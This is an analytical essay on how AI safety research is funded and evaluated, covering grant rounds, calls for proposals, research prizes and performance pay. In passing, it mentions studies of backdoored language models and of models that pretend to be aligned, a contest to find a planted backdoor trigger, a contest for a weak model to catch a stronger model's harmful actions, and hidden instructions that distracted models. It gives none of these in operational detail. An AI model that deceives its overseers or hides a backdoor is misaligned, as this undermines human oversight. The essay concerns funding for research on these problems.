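The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals, for work on risks to humanity's long-term future. A large part of this work is on AI safety. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes an $875,150 round that the managers allocated by voting independently and then talking until they agreed.

Two years later, Sempere (2021), an outsider, reviewed the results of that round and the one before it. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and judged whether the grant had met expectations. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

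| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the share would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found the rate disappointing at first but thought it might be right for a funder that accepts many failures in return for a few large successes. When he followed up with some of the grantees who had seemed to produce nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a quick search makes a fund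 of this kind look worse than it is.

The ratings are also weak evidence of what the grants caused. One grant paid $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but the channel's audience was already growing and it had income from supporters, so it might have grown without the grant. It's also unclear how many viewers became researchers or donors.

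Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did better than the rest. A fund could therefore try to raise its success rate by paying people who have already done good work unpaid. But these people are also more likely than newcomers to continue without a grant, so the fund might report more successes while having caused fewer of them.

The fund was much larger when it next published detailed figures (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those that passed a first check, and the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. One manager, Oliver Habryka, aimed to set stipends about 30% below industry pay. He wanted to keep talented people from leaving for industry without attracting applicants who mainly wanted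 easy money and little supervision.

Money ran short at the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a wider fall in funding. The managers raised their bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of their earlier 2022 grants. By mid-2023 they had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of applications that passed the new bar. Many of the people waiting were probably living on short stipends, and Tham and colleagues' results suggest that some would have left the field.

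In a later online discussion, an outsider complained about grantees who seemed to have produced little, including independent researchers with no published papers. A fund manager offered to check those cases against the fund's internal progress reports. The manager also wrote that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results, agreed that more public evaluation was needed, and hoped to make it a priority. The fund does not appear to have published a full evaluation since.

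The fund may already have the data for a good evaluation. Its managers gave applications numerical ratings, so an evaluator could compare people whose ratings fell between the old funding bar and the new one. Those who applied early in 2022 got money, while equally rated people who applied in 2023 mostly did not. If 200 of the 327 grants came before the change, the 28% of them that fell between the two bars would be 56 grants. With 56 rejected applicants for comparison, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.53 standard deviations, nearly as large as for a draw at the Alignment Project. The two groups would also have applied at different times, which matters because interest in AI safety and the number of applications rose sharply in 2023. Still, this would be better than judging grantees without any comparison group.

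### How calls for proposals steer topics

A funder that issues a call for proposals chooses the topic before the researchers, and this visibly affected what Open Philanthropy funded in 2024. An outside analyst spent a few hours sorting its public grants for that year, mostly by title, and found that $28 million went to technical AI safety, 68% of it to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do and how they behave. Most of these evaluation and benchmark grants were connected with a single call for language model benchmarks.

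By the same count, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. The fall may be partly due to the public database leaving out some large grants. The foundation's own, broader total for 2024 was $168 million. The count is better evidence of how much one call for proposals can shift a portfolio than of how much the foundation spent.

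The 2025 call was much broader. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including backdoors, experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of methods for examining a model's internal workings. It set a high standard for proposals in three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. The budget of about $40 million was larger than the analyst's total for 2024. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for evaluations at the same time.

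The foundation acknowledged that the list reflected what its evaluators knew about and was not meant to rank topics by importance. Applicants still had good reason to heed it, because the call advised anyone choosing between topics to avoid the three with a high bar. If other funders don't support those three, the field will neglect them because of what the evaluators didn't know. The list also doesn't show what the foundation ended up funding, which depends on who applied.

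Later papers on the eight favoured topics would not be enough to show that the call had worked. The foundation presumably favoured topics where it expected progress, and other researchers may have seen the same opportunities. Azoulay and colleagues faced this problem with promising areas of medicine and solved it by using the fact that luck partly determined which proposals near the cutoff were funded. Open Philanthropy could create a similar comparison by randomly choosing which of several equally good topics to advertise first.

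Coefficient Giving's largest grants since it took that name have gone to organisations, including Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. This leaves more of the choice of topics to the heads of those organisations, who know the research better than a grantmaker does. It also means that a few people decide how a large share of the money is used, based on their own views of what matters.

Industry calls for proposals steer research in the same way, on a smaller scale. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluations of AI agents and synthetic content. The labs' Frontier Model Forum reports that the fund chose its latest 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, at least six are evaluations, benchmarks or other measurements. The Forum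 took over the fund after the outside body that ran it announced in June 2025 that the body was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects. These may well be useful, but the labs have little reason to let a fund they manage support research that would make their products harder to sell.

### The Alignment Project's first round

Britain's Alignment Project set out to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) says the problem needs expertise from researchers in many fields who may never have considered it. The institute received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

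The institute scheduled one week to judge every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability, and whether the results could be used. The 101 shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a staff member. About 7% of all applicants won a grant, compared with nearly 60% of those on the shortlist. The institute therefore rejected most applicants in the shortest stage, when reviewers had the least information.

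The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design and information design, the branches of economics that study how to set rules and incentives and what information to give people. They plan to study how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and whether designing it to forget some things could make it easier to control. Economists already use these tools, so the change in direction is smaller than it looks. That fits Myers's finding that scientists mostly respond to funding calls close to their past work. The grants may bring economists' methods into AI safety without turning many economists into full-time safety researchers.

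Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, with £27 million going to 60 projects. Grantees could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team, so an evaluator could not easily separate the effect of the money from that of this help.

When UK AISI announced the winners of its first round of grants in February 2026, it said that a second round would open in the summer, but none did. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The page also says that the first round awarded more than £27 million, which was the programme's whole announced budget, so the money may have run out. The delay gives researchers who spent months preparing to enter a new field a reason to return to their old one.

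The funded projects have been under way for about a year at most, which is too short to judge them by published results. The institute can already check whether grantees have made their planned hires and how much of their own time they spend on the project. It could ask rejected applicants the same questions about the work they proposed. If many of them are doing that work anyway, the grants have added less research than they funded.

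### Speed, discretion and written criteria

Some critics think AI safety funders rely too much on informal judgement. The most detailed complaint comes from a former referee of American homelessness grants who later ran an AI policy group. In the homelessness programmes, independent judges scored every application against published criteria. A housing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling residents in health insurance. Applicants could see the scores and work out why they had lost. The critic says the main AI safety funders apply no such criteria to most grants for AI governance, which covers laws, policies and institutions for AI. As a result, the policy group never knew what its donors expected for their money.

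The critic had a personal stake. The complaint also fits technical research less well. The Alignment Project used five criteria and a review panel, Open Philanthropy published what it wanted in each of its 21 areas, and the Long-Term Future Fund rates applications numerically. Homelessness programmes also have results that anyone can count, whereas a research funder that awarded points for papers or citations would encourage applicants to produce more of them, whether or not they improved safety.

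Discretion can also let grantmakers fund work that a fixed list of criteria would reject. According to Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka supported several grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner while strongly disagreeing with his choice of topics. Habryka thought that Turner's work was good of its kind and had shown him to be partly wrong, and he counted these grants among the fund's best of recent years. If the fund had used a scoring form that gave heavy weight to "promising direction", it could have rejected Turner. But Habryka was judging his own decision, and nobody knows how many equally good applicants were rejected because a fund manager disliked their topic.

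The speed of grant decisions also matters. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call initially asked applicants for only 300 words, promised most of them a reply within two weeks, and aimed to decide within about two months. A researcher choosing between a grant and a job offer may not be able to wait much longer. For a $37,000 stipend, a long review could also cost more in staff time than it saves by preventing bad grants.

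A grantmaker can still write down a score and a short prediction before deciding. The prediction might be that the grantee will finish two experiments within a year, or will still be working on safety after three years. This takes a few minutes and doesn't bind anyone. To judge whether grants had done "as well as expected", Sempere had to work out afterwards what the managers had expected, and their reasons were sometimes unclear to him. With written predictions, he could have checked, and the fund could have found out which managers were good at predicting success.

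Funders have fair reasons to keep some of their grant evaluations private. Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, partly because a harsh and possibly mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its 2017 review for similar reasons. But a funder can publish overall results, such as how often its predictions came true and what happened to applicants it rejected, without identifying anyone.

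An informal process is harder to justify for larger grants. A few weeks of extra review make little difference to an organisation that will receive $70 million over two years, and a mistake would cost as much as nearly 1,900 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. There are also too few large grants to determine statistically which ones worked. When considering a large grant, the funder should ask outside experts to score the proposal separately before they discuss it, and should publish the main reasons for its decision and the results it expects.

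## Offering prizes for solutions to safety problems

A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but entrants have to finance their own work and the funder has to be able to recognise a solution. AI safety funders have run contests since 2017. Their announcements show who won and how many people entered, but contain little information about what the entrants would have done without the contest.

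### When a prize should beat a grant

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when a solution is easy to check and when the contest can attract publicity. If the funder already knows who is likely to solve the problem, a grant to that person is simpler. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found similar advice in the policy literature, which recommends prizes when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not, or when inventors have no market for the solution. Many safety methods have no market, because they only add to an AI lab's costs. Kudymowa and her co-authors had little confidence in this advice because they couldn't find out what some of it was based on.

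The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a contest that fits these conditions. They planted a backdoor in a language model whose weights anyone could download, and offered $50,000 for working out the trigger. They could easily check an answer because they knew the trigger, but they couldn't know in advance who would find it.

The need to self-finance keeps some good researchers out. Suppose a prize is worth $50,000, an entry takes four months, and the entrant gives up or spends $20,000 in that time. With an even chance of winning, the average gain is

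0.5 × $50,000 − $20,000 = $5,000.

Entering looks worthwhile, but half the time the entrant ends up $20,000 poorer. How much that matters depends on their savings. Economists often assume that people value each doubling of their savings equally. On that assumption, an even chance of ending up with either of two amounts of savings is worth the same as having the square root of their product for certain.

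| Entrant | Savings after winning | Savings after losing | What entering is worth | Savings if they stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 saved, no other income | $55,000 | $5,000 | $16,600 | $25,000 |
| $200,000 saved, no other income | $230,000 | $180,000 | $203,500 | $200,000 |
| $25,000 saved, employer pays for the four months | $75,000 | $25,000 | $43,300 | $25,000 |

All three are equally likely to win, but the researcher with $25,000 and no income should not enter. On these assumptions, entering makes sense for someone without an income only if they have more than $60,000 in savings. The funder could make it worthwhile for the poorer researcher to enter by raising the prize to more than $120,000, or by paying $20,000 in advance, which would be a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may make such grants for its inspection prize.

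A 50% chance of winning is also an optimistic assumption. In the two best-documented AI safety contests, roughly 15% of entries won a full prize when there were many entries. At those odds, a $20,000 entry would lose money on average, even for a rich entrant, so anyone who enters must want something besides the money or have someone else paying for their time. People who are already paid for their time are also the most likely to have done the work anyway.

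### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on the online forum LessWrong, started the AI Alignment Prize with the researcher Paul Christiano, who funded it. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment and accepted blog posts as well as papers. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the first round a success and tripled the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. Participation then fell, as the published results for the second round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) and the third (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) show. After the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the contest in a final *Announcement*.

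| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The awards add up to $60,000. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a forum summary edited by NunoSempere, gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.

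Entries fell by three quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. A new rule limiting each participant to one entry in the last round may explain part of the fall, but the organisers had noticed a drop before they introduced it. They had also given people twice as long to work on their entries.

One organiser, who had proposed closing the contest, thought that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger motive, but a contest with fewer entries each round also loses prestige. He suspected that a prize ten times as large would mostly attract bad entries. He also didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing. NunoSempere's summary also mentions the demands on the organisers' time.

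Some readers disagreed with the decision. One argued that a prize needs to run for more than a year before researchers start planning around it, so a funder should promise several rounds at the start. Another felt discouraged in the second round because the winning entries looked so polished, and guessed that about 30 people who didn't normally work on alignment had tried once and given up. Mowshowitz promised to write up what he had learned, but readers were still asking for the write-up long afterwards.

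Two winners' accounts suggest that the prize led to good work. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. He said that his draft had been one-fifth finished for months, that he would probably not have completed it without the prize, and that the prize had started him writing publicly. He and another researcher then turned the classification into a paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with an essay setting out her research agenda, said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all. Both already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, so the prize didn't bring them into the field. But it usefully got them to write down and publish what they were thinking about, at a cost of only a few thousand dollars.

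The awards were also concentrated, with Garrabrant, Kosoy and a student named Alexander Turner winning or sharing eight of the 17. After the last round, one reader could find no winner with a full-time project outside alignment. The reader thought all of them either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that would let them do so.

Turner replied that he had been an exception. When he wrote his winning posts for the third round, he was doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had spent perhaps five to ten hours a week over several months thinking about his main idea, a way to stop an AI system from causing side effects. A second post took about 13 hours, some of them on a flight. He still had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant.

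Turner's case is weaker evidence for prizes than it first appears, because he had also developed the idea for an internship application and a statistics project. But he later shared the top award in the fourth round, by which time he had been an intern at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley (CHAI, 2019). The Long-Term Future Fund then gave him grants, which paid him in advance. An open contest can give an unknown student a record that a grantmaker can judge. After hearing Turner's account, another participant in the discussion concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards more than a high-stakes competition, and suggested paying people to study and to mentor others.

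The organisers could have excluded work that would have happened anyway. A reader suggested something like this after the second round, when the top award went to a 67-page paper already in progress. The funder's side replied that such a rule would be hard to apply and would push every winner to claim that the prize had made the difference. That objection seems right if the rule is used to pick winners, but an organiser could still ask all entrants how many hours they spent and who paid for them, without letting the answers affect the award. Another proposal was to deduct from the winnings any salary or grant already received for the work, which would direct more of the money to people like Turner but give entrants a reason to hide their funding.

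### A contest on one hard problem

Christiano's next contest had a much narrower subject. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation he ran, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, which means getting an AI model to give answers that match the information it has learned.

The centre illustrated the problem with a diamond guarded by a camera. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so the picture looks normal. An AI model that predicts what the camera will show may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developer wants to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce a reporter that answers from the model's information, or one that gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people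 can check the truth, so ordinary training has trouble telling them apart.

Nobody had solved this problem, so the Alignment Research Center needed a way to reward partial progress. It published a list of counterexamples, imagined situations where the known training strategies would fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample on the list, even if the judges could defeat it with a new one, and $50,000 for a new idea that looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new insight. The $5,000 offer was close to a bounty, because an entrant could win without beating anyone else.

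In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the judges reported 197 proposals. They gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. The judges were surprised by how many good entries they received and found some new tricks and counterexamples in them, but most entries explored approaches that the centre had already considered.

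The contest achieved little for its cost if judged by the new solutions it produced. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on how to reason when one assumes that quantities are independent until shown otherwise, a question it described as central to its approach to ELK at the time. None of the families of winning proposals addressed that question.

But according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people the centre might hire, and under its rules a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. An evaluator should therefore count how many entrants took up alignment research afterwards, and compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed a prize. Some winners wouldn't count as newcomers, such as Abram Demski, who had shared a first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize.

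### Contests for failures and for arguments

Other contests offered prizes for evidence about AI systems instead of methods for making them safe. The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such a task could reveal a training flaw that more computing power would make worse. The organisers received more than 80 submissions over two rounds and gave 11 third prizes. They awarded no grand prize because they found no robust problem that seemed likely to matter in the long run.

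Anyone could run the winning tasks, but interpreting the results was harder. In one task, models had to judge whether a simple logical argument was valid, and larger models did worse. A reader then pointed out that the correct answer seemed to be "yes" every time, so the larger models might have been more inclined to answer "no" rather than worse at logic. Another task showed that instructions hidden in a text could distract models that were supposed to edit it. A newer model got it right once a reader changed a capital letter to lower case.

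Researchers at Google later tried all 11 tasks on larger models. Performance kept falling as the models grew on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first and then recovered. The contest therefore gave developers a collection of failures to study, but most of these did not predict well how still larger models would behave.

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid six entries a total of $225,000 in 2023 for arguments that could change the foundation's views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect such AI within 30 years.

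Open Philanthropy found what it considered the best recent challenge to its views outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people tried to persuade each other about existential risks. A tournament that size needs staff and many participants, and few organisations would start one for a small chance at $50,000. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022 for its future research.

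### What prizes have done in other fields

Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish whether prizes for solving a stated problem increase innovation. It covered contests held by England's Royal Agricultural Society between 1839 and 1939, with about 15,000 entries. In one version of the analysis, each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers believed that the effect was positive but doubted that evidence from Victorian farm machinery would help much in estimating its size in a modern contest.

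A second study looked at the 2005 contest in which the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a self-driving vehicle. Over the following ten years, researchers who took part had 31% more co-authors a year than similar researchers who did not, and more of those co-authors came from other disciplines. This is encouraging for anyone trying to bring outsiders into a young field like AI safety. But people who join a large team contest may already be unusually sociable, and having more co-authors doesn't guarantee better research.

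The evidence for prizes that honour past work is stronger. One study covered 405 scientific prizes and about 11,000 research topics. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more scientists entering them than matched topics that had not won. Kudymowa and colleagues give this result a lot of weight. However, prize committees may pick topics that are already about to grow, for reasons that matching cannot account for. Another study found that prizes can draw citations away from researchers who work close to the winner, so losses to those researchers may offset some of the growth.

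Prizes can also attract other people's money. The reviewers collected reports of entrants spending 2 to 50 times the prize money, and guessed that the average for prizes of at least $100,000 is 2 to 10 times. They hadn't checked the figures and suspected that successful contests are studied more often. Estimates also vary for a single contest. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight, drew in at least $100 million according to one source, while entrants spent 40 times the prize money according to another.

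An AI safety funder should also be careful with this multiple because the entrants would be different. The X Prize attracted rich backers and companies that wanted publicity, but many likely entrants in an alignment contest work for non-profits that Coefficient Giving already funds. If they spend $500,000 of staff time competing for a $100,000 prize, the field gains no new money, and Coefficient Giving has in effect paid for the contest several times over. The multiple is useful only when the effort comes from people, such as mathematicians or software engineers, who would otherwise have worked on something else.

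Prize size seems to matter less than one might expect. Kudymowa and colleagues looked at six studies. Two found that money spurred innovation, and four found that medals worked better. They advised funders to spend on prestige and visibility. This advice fits the Alignment Prize organiser's explanation of why entries fell, but prestige is also expensive. A specialist on cultural prizes estimated that running a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more once the sponsor pays for publicity and administration.

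In about 10,000 software contests, people put in more effort when they had fewer competitors, but smaller contests were less likely to produce an exceptional solution. For very uncertain problems, larger contests did better overall. A study of 166 scientific challenges found that people from fields distant from the problem were more likely to succeed. Both results favour an open contest for a problem like ELK, provided that outsiders can understand it. The reviewers also cite experiments in which a single large prize produced more novel ideas than several smaller ones, but discouraged the losers when another contest followed, so a funder planning several rounds should divide the money.

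### Badly stated goals, secrecy and duplicated work

If a funder describes the winning condition badly, entrants will meet it without solving the problem. A badly chosen question can also draw good people away from more important work. In a quick 2022 study of a possible very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities suggested that a funder should go ahead only if nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants like it, and someone sceptical of the whole idea has tried to find fault with it. It also said that alignment researchers disagreed about which questions mattered most, so few questions would have passed.

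A funder can instead leave the decision to a panel of judges, who can reject an entry that meets the rules but doesn't serve the prize's purpose. Delaney warns that judging takes up experts' time and that entrants will start writing what they think the judges want to hear. The ELK judges admitted that they were unsure about many decisions and applied slightly different standards in the first and second halves of the contest, and they didn't have time to correct mistakes. They also had to deal with conflicts of interest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says that Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't been on the centre's board.

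Secrecy does more harm in research than in building an aircraft. An entrant who shares an early result, a useful piece of software or a failed idea may help a rival to win. Delaney suggests paying for partial results and promising failures on condition that the entrants publish them. The ELK rules allowed for some of this sharing. When several people submitted a similar idea, the organisers could publish it with credit and a counterexample. Later entrants had to overcome that counterexample, so they could see which approaches to drop.

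The prize didn't prevent much duplication. The judges could sort about 90% of the 197 proposals into a small number of families, and 16 people or teams submitted prize-worthy proposals in the same family. A grantmaker who saw 16 similar applications would probably have funded two or three. Duplication is less wasteful when the purpose is to teach newcomers or to find people to hire, because a recruiter learns something from seeing how different people tackle the same problem.

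### The case for larger prizes

Some funders have considered much larger sums. Karnofsky discussed a prize of about $1 billion as a rough placeholder. To estimate how much work such a prize would attract, Rethink Priorities used the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. It guessed that people had spent 7 million hours on them, and that a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. If a $100 million prize drew the same interest as a $1 billion one, each hour would cost about $570.

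Salaries would cost much less. At $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the same 175,000 hours would cost $17.5 million. But the funder pays the $100 million only if somebody succeeds, and a famous prize might interest mathematicians who would never apply for a safety job. The estimate took about 16 hours of research by someone new to the subject, who later doubted the comparison because the Millennium problems are already very prestigious among mathematicians.

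Large prizes can also take many years to win. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight was won after 18 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had awarded one of its seven Millennium prizes after 22 years, according to AI Impacts' incomplete list, *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022). A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years can't wait that long.

Delaney is sceptical of a single giant prize for "solving alignment" because nobody can specify the solution and progress will probably come in small steps. He prefers prizes for equipment that others can test, such as a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them. The funder could state the required cost and performance and then test a prototype. He also proposes a contest in which a weak model has to catch a stronger model's harmful actions, with a minimum success rate and a fixed limit on compute.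 He thinks AI policy is a poor subject for prizes because the quality of policy projects is hard to judge.

He adds that a donor whose investments are growing fast could pay out more than twice as much by waiting for results instead of making grants now, and that AI systems might by then be able to do much of the judging. A reader of his post replied that the donor gains from waiting only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone's money doubles in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. Researchers who live on their savings while they compete also lose those returns, and many would need a salary before a prize is paid.

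## Paying for measured results

A prize pays for the solution to one problem, while performance pay depends on a number, such as papers published or a score on a safety test. Performance pay can work well when that number reflects most of the job. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) cites studies in which windscreen installers and tree planters got more done when their employers paid them by the piece. In research, the number usually leaves out something the funder cares about.

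### How a bonus can lower the value of research

When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should pay no bonus at all. In one of their examples, a homeowner hiring a builder for a renovation can see whether the work finishes on time, but can't specify courtesy or attention to detail in a contract. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract is a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This is true even if the builder doesn't mind an uncertain income, so the argument doesn't depend on the usual objection that performance pay is risky for the worker.

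Suppose a safety researcher has ten hours a week for a project. Each hour spent on a new training method raises a model's score on a safety benchmark by one point. The researcher spends the remaining hours checking whether the improvement is real, by looking for situations where the method fails. The funder sees the score but not the checks. The week's work is worth

$100 × (hours on the score) × (hours of checking),

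so an unchecked score is worth nothing. The researcher cares about the result too, but only a tenth as much as the funder does, and also wants the bonus. The best split for the researcher is then five hours on the score plus one more for every $20 of bonus per point.

| Bonus per point | Hours on the score | Hours of checking | Value of the research | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | $2,500 | $0 |
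| $20 | 6 | 4 | $2,400 | $120 |
| $60 | 8 | 2 | $1,600 | $480 |
| $100 | 10 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

As the bonus rises, the score gain doubles from five points to ten while the value of the research falls to zero. A funder who looked only at the score would think the bonus had worked.

A bonus might also make the researcher work longer. If the researcher worked 12 hours and the bonus were $60 a point, they would spend nine hours on the score and three on checking. That work would be worth $2,700, which is $200 more than with no bonus, but the bonus would cost $540.

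Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the best bonus when the second task is unmeasured. In simplified notation, it is

(B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + r × v × k).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. s is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one. In the denominator, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, v is how much luck affects the measurement, and k is how much the bonus has to rise to get another unit of effort.

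A more precise benchmark lowers v but doesn't change the top half. Suppose another hour of work on the score is worth $100, another hour of checking is worth $150, and every hour spent on the score is taken from checking. The top half is then −$50, so the funder should discourage further work on the score, however accurate the benchmark is. But if work on the score also makes checking easier, for example because both use the same software, s is negative and a larger bonus makes sense.

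The case for a fixed wage assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks. This assumption seems reasonable for many safety researchers, who could often earn more in other jobs. It is less reasonable for a contractor with no interest in the subject, who may do as little as possible for a fixed fee.

An employer can also put measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs. A research group could tie part of an engineer's pay to how quickly and correctly they run standard tests, and pay a colleague a fixed salary to look for failures the tests miss. When an employer can't measure the work, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest limiting other activities that compete for the worker's time. A funder paying someone's full salary could restrict paid consulting.

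### Cash bonuses for papers

Several governments have tried to increase research output by rewarding publication. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) studied submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of the countries introduced a reward during that period. Some paid authors in cash, some tied promotion or salary to publications, and some used publications to decide how to divide public money among universities.

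South Korea's science ministry paid a cash bonus of $3,000 for a paper in a leading journal, while some Chinese institutes paid half a year's salary or more. Franzoni and her co-authors compared each country's submissions and publications before and after its incentives changed, allowing for trends common to all countries and for spending on university research.

| What publishing affected | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in published papers (95% range) |
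|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (−46% to +78%) |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% (+11% to +63%) |
| The university's funding | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (−6% to +56%) |

The estimated effect of the cash bonuses on publications is close to zero, but so imprecise that the bonuses could have cut publications by almost half or raised them by three quarters. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) therefore went too far in reporting that the bonuses had no effect on publication success. The difference between cash and promotion is also uncertain, since the two ranges overlap. The rise in submissions is much clearer.

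*Science* accepted 7.3% of submissions over the period, so a $3,000 bonus was worth about $220 per submission on average. That is hardly enough to pay for a better experiment, but it may persuade someone to send a finished paper to *Science* before trying another journal, which would help explain why submissions rose so much. The journal published about 800 papers a year throughout, so extra papers from one country displaced those from another, and editors had more to read.

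Franzoni and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect, partly because governments may have made other reforms at the same time. The acceptance rate also fell in the countries that paid cash, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when they adjusted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors.

AI safety researchers often publish online without waiting for a journal, so if a funder paid a bonus per paper, no referees would screen out the weak ones. If it paid only for papers accepted at a major conference, referees would screen them, but they would probably have more submissions to review. Rewards through promotion seem more promising because a committee can read the papers and consider several years of work, but the evidence for such rewards is thin because it comes from only two countries.

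### Pay that allows for early failure

Performance pay can also discourage people from trying a new approach, because new approaches often do worse at first. Ederer and Manso tested whether a different payment schedule would help, using an experiment at Harvard Business School. In it, 379 people managed a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. Each began with a letter from the previous manager describing a fairly profitable strategy in the business district. The best location was the school, but it needed a different recipe and price, so players who moved there usually lost money until they found the right combination.

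The researchers assigned people at random to one of five payment schemes.

| Payment | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage in every round | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 rounds if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

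People paid for profits from the first round mostly made small changes to the old manager's strategy. Those on a fixed wage explored more but less systematically. Only 55% of them carefully recorded their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for profits in the last ten rounds. Delayed profit pay had a statistically significant advantage over a fixed wage, but the difference between the fixed wage and ordinary performance pay was not significant.

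The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of delayed pay. The researchers set the profit target so that players could reach it without leaving the business district, which made staying there the safe choice. A one-year grant renewed based on results could have a similar effect on a researcher who knows how to produce a modest paper within the year.
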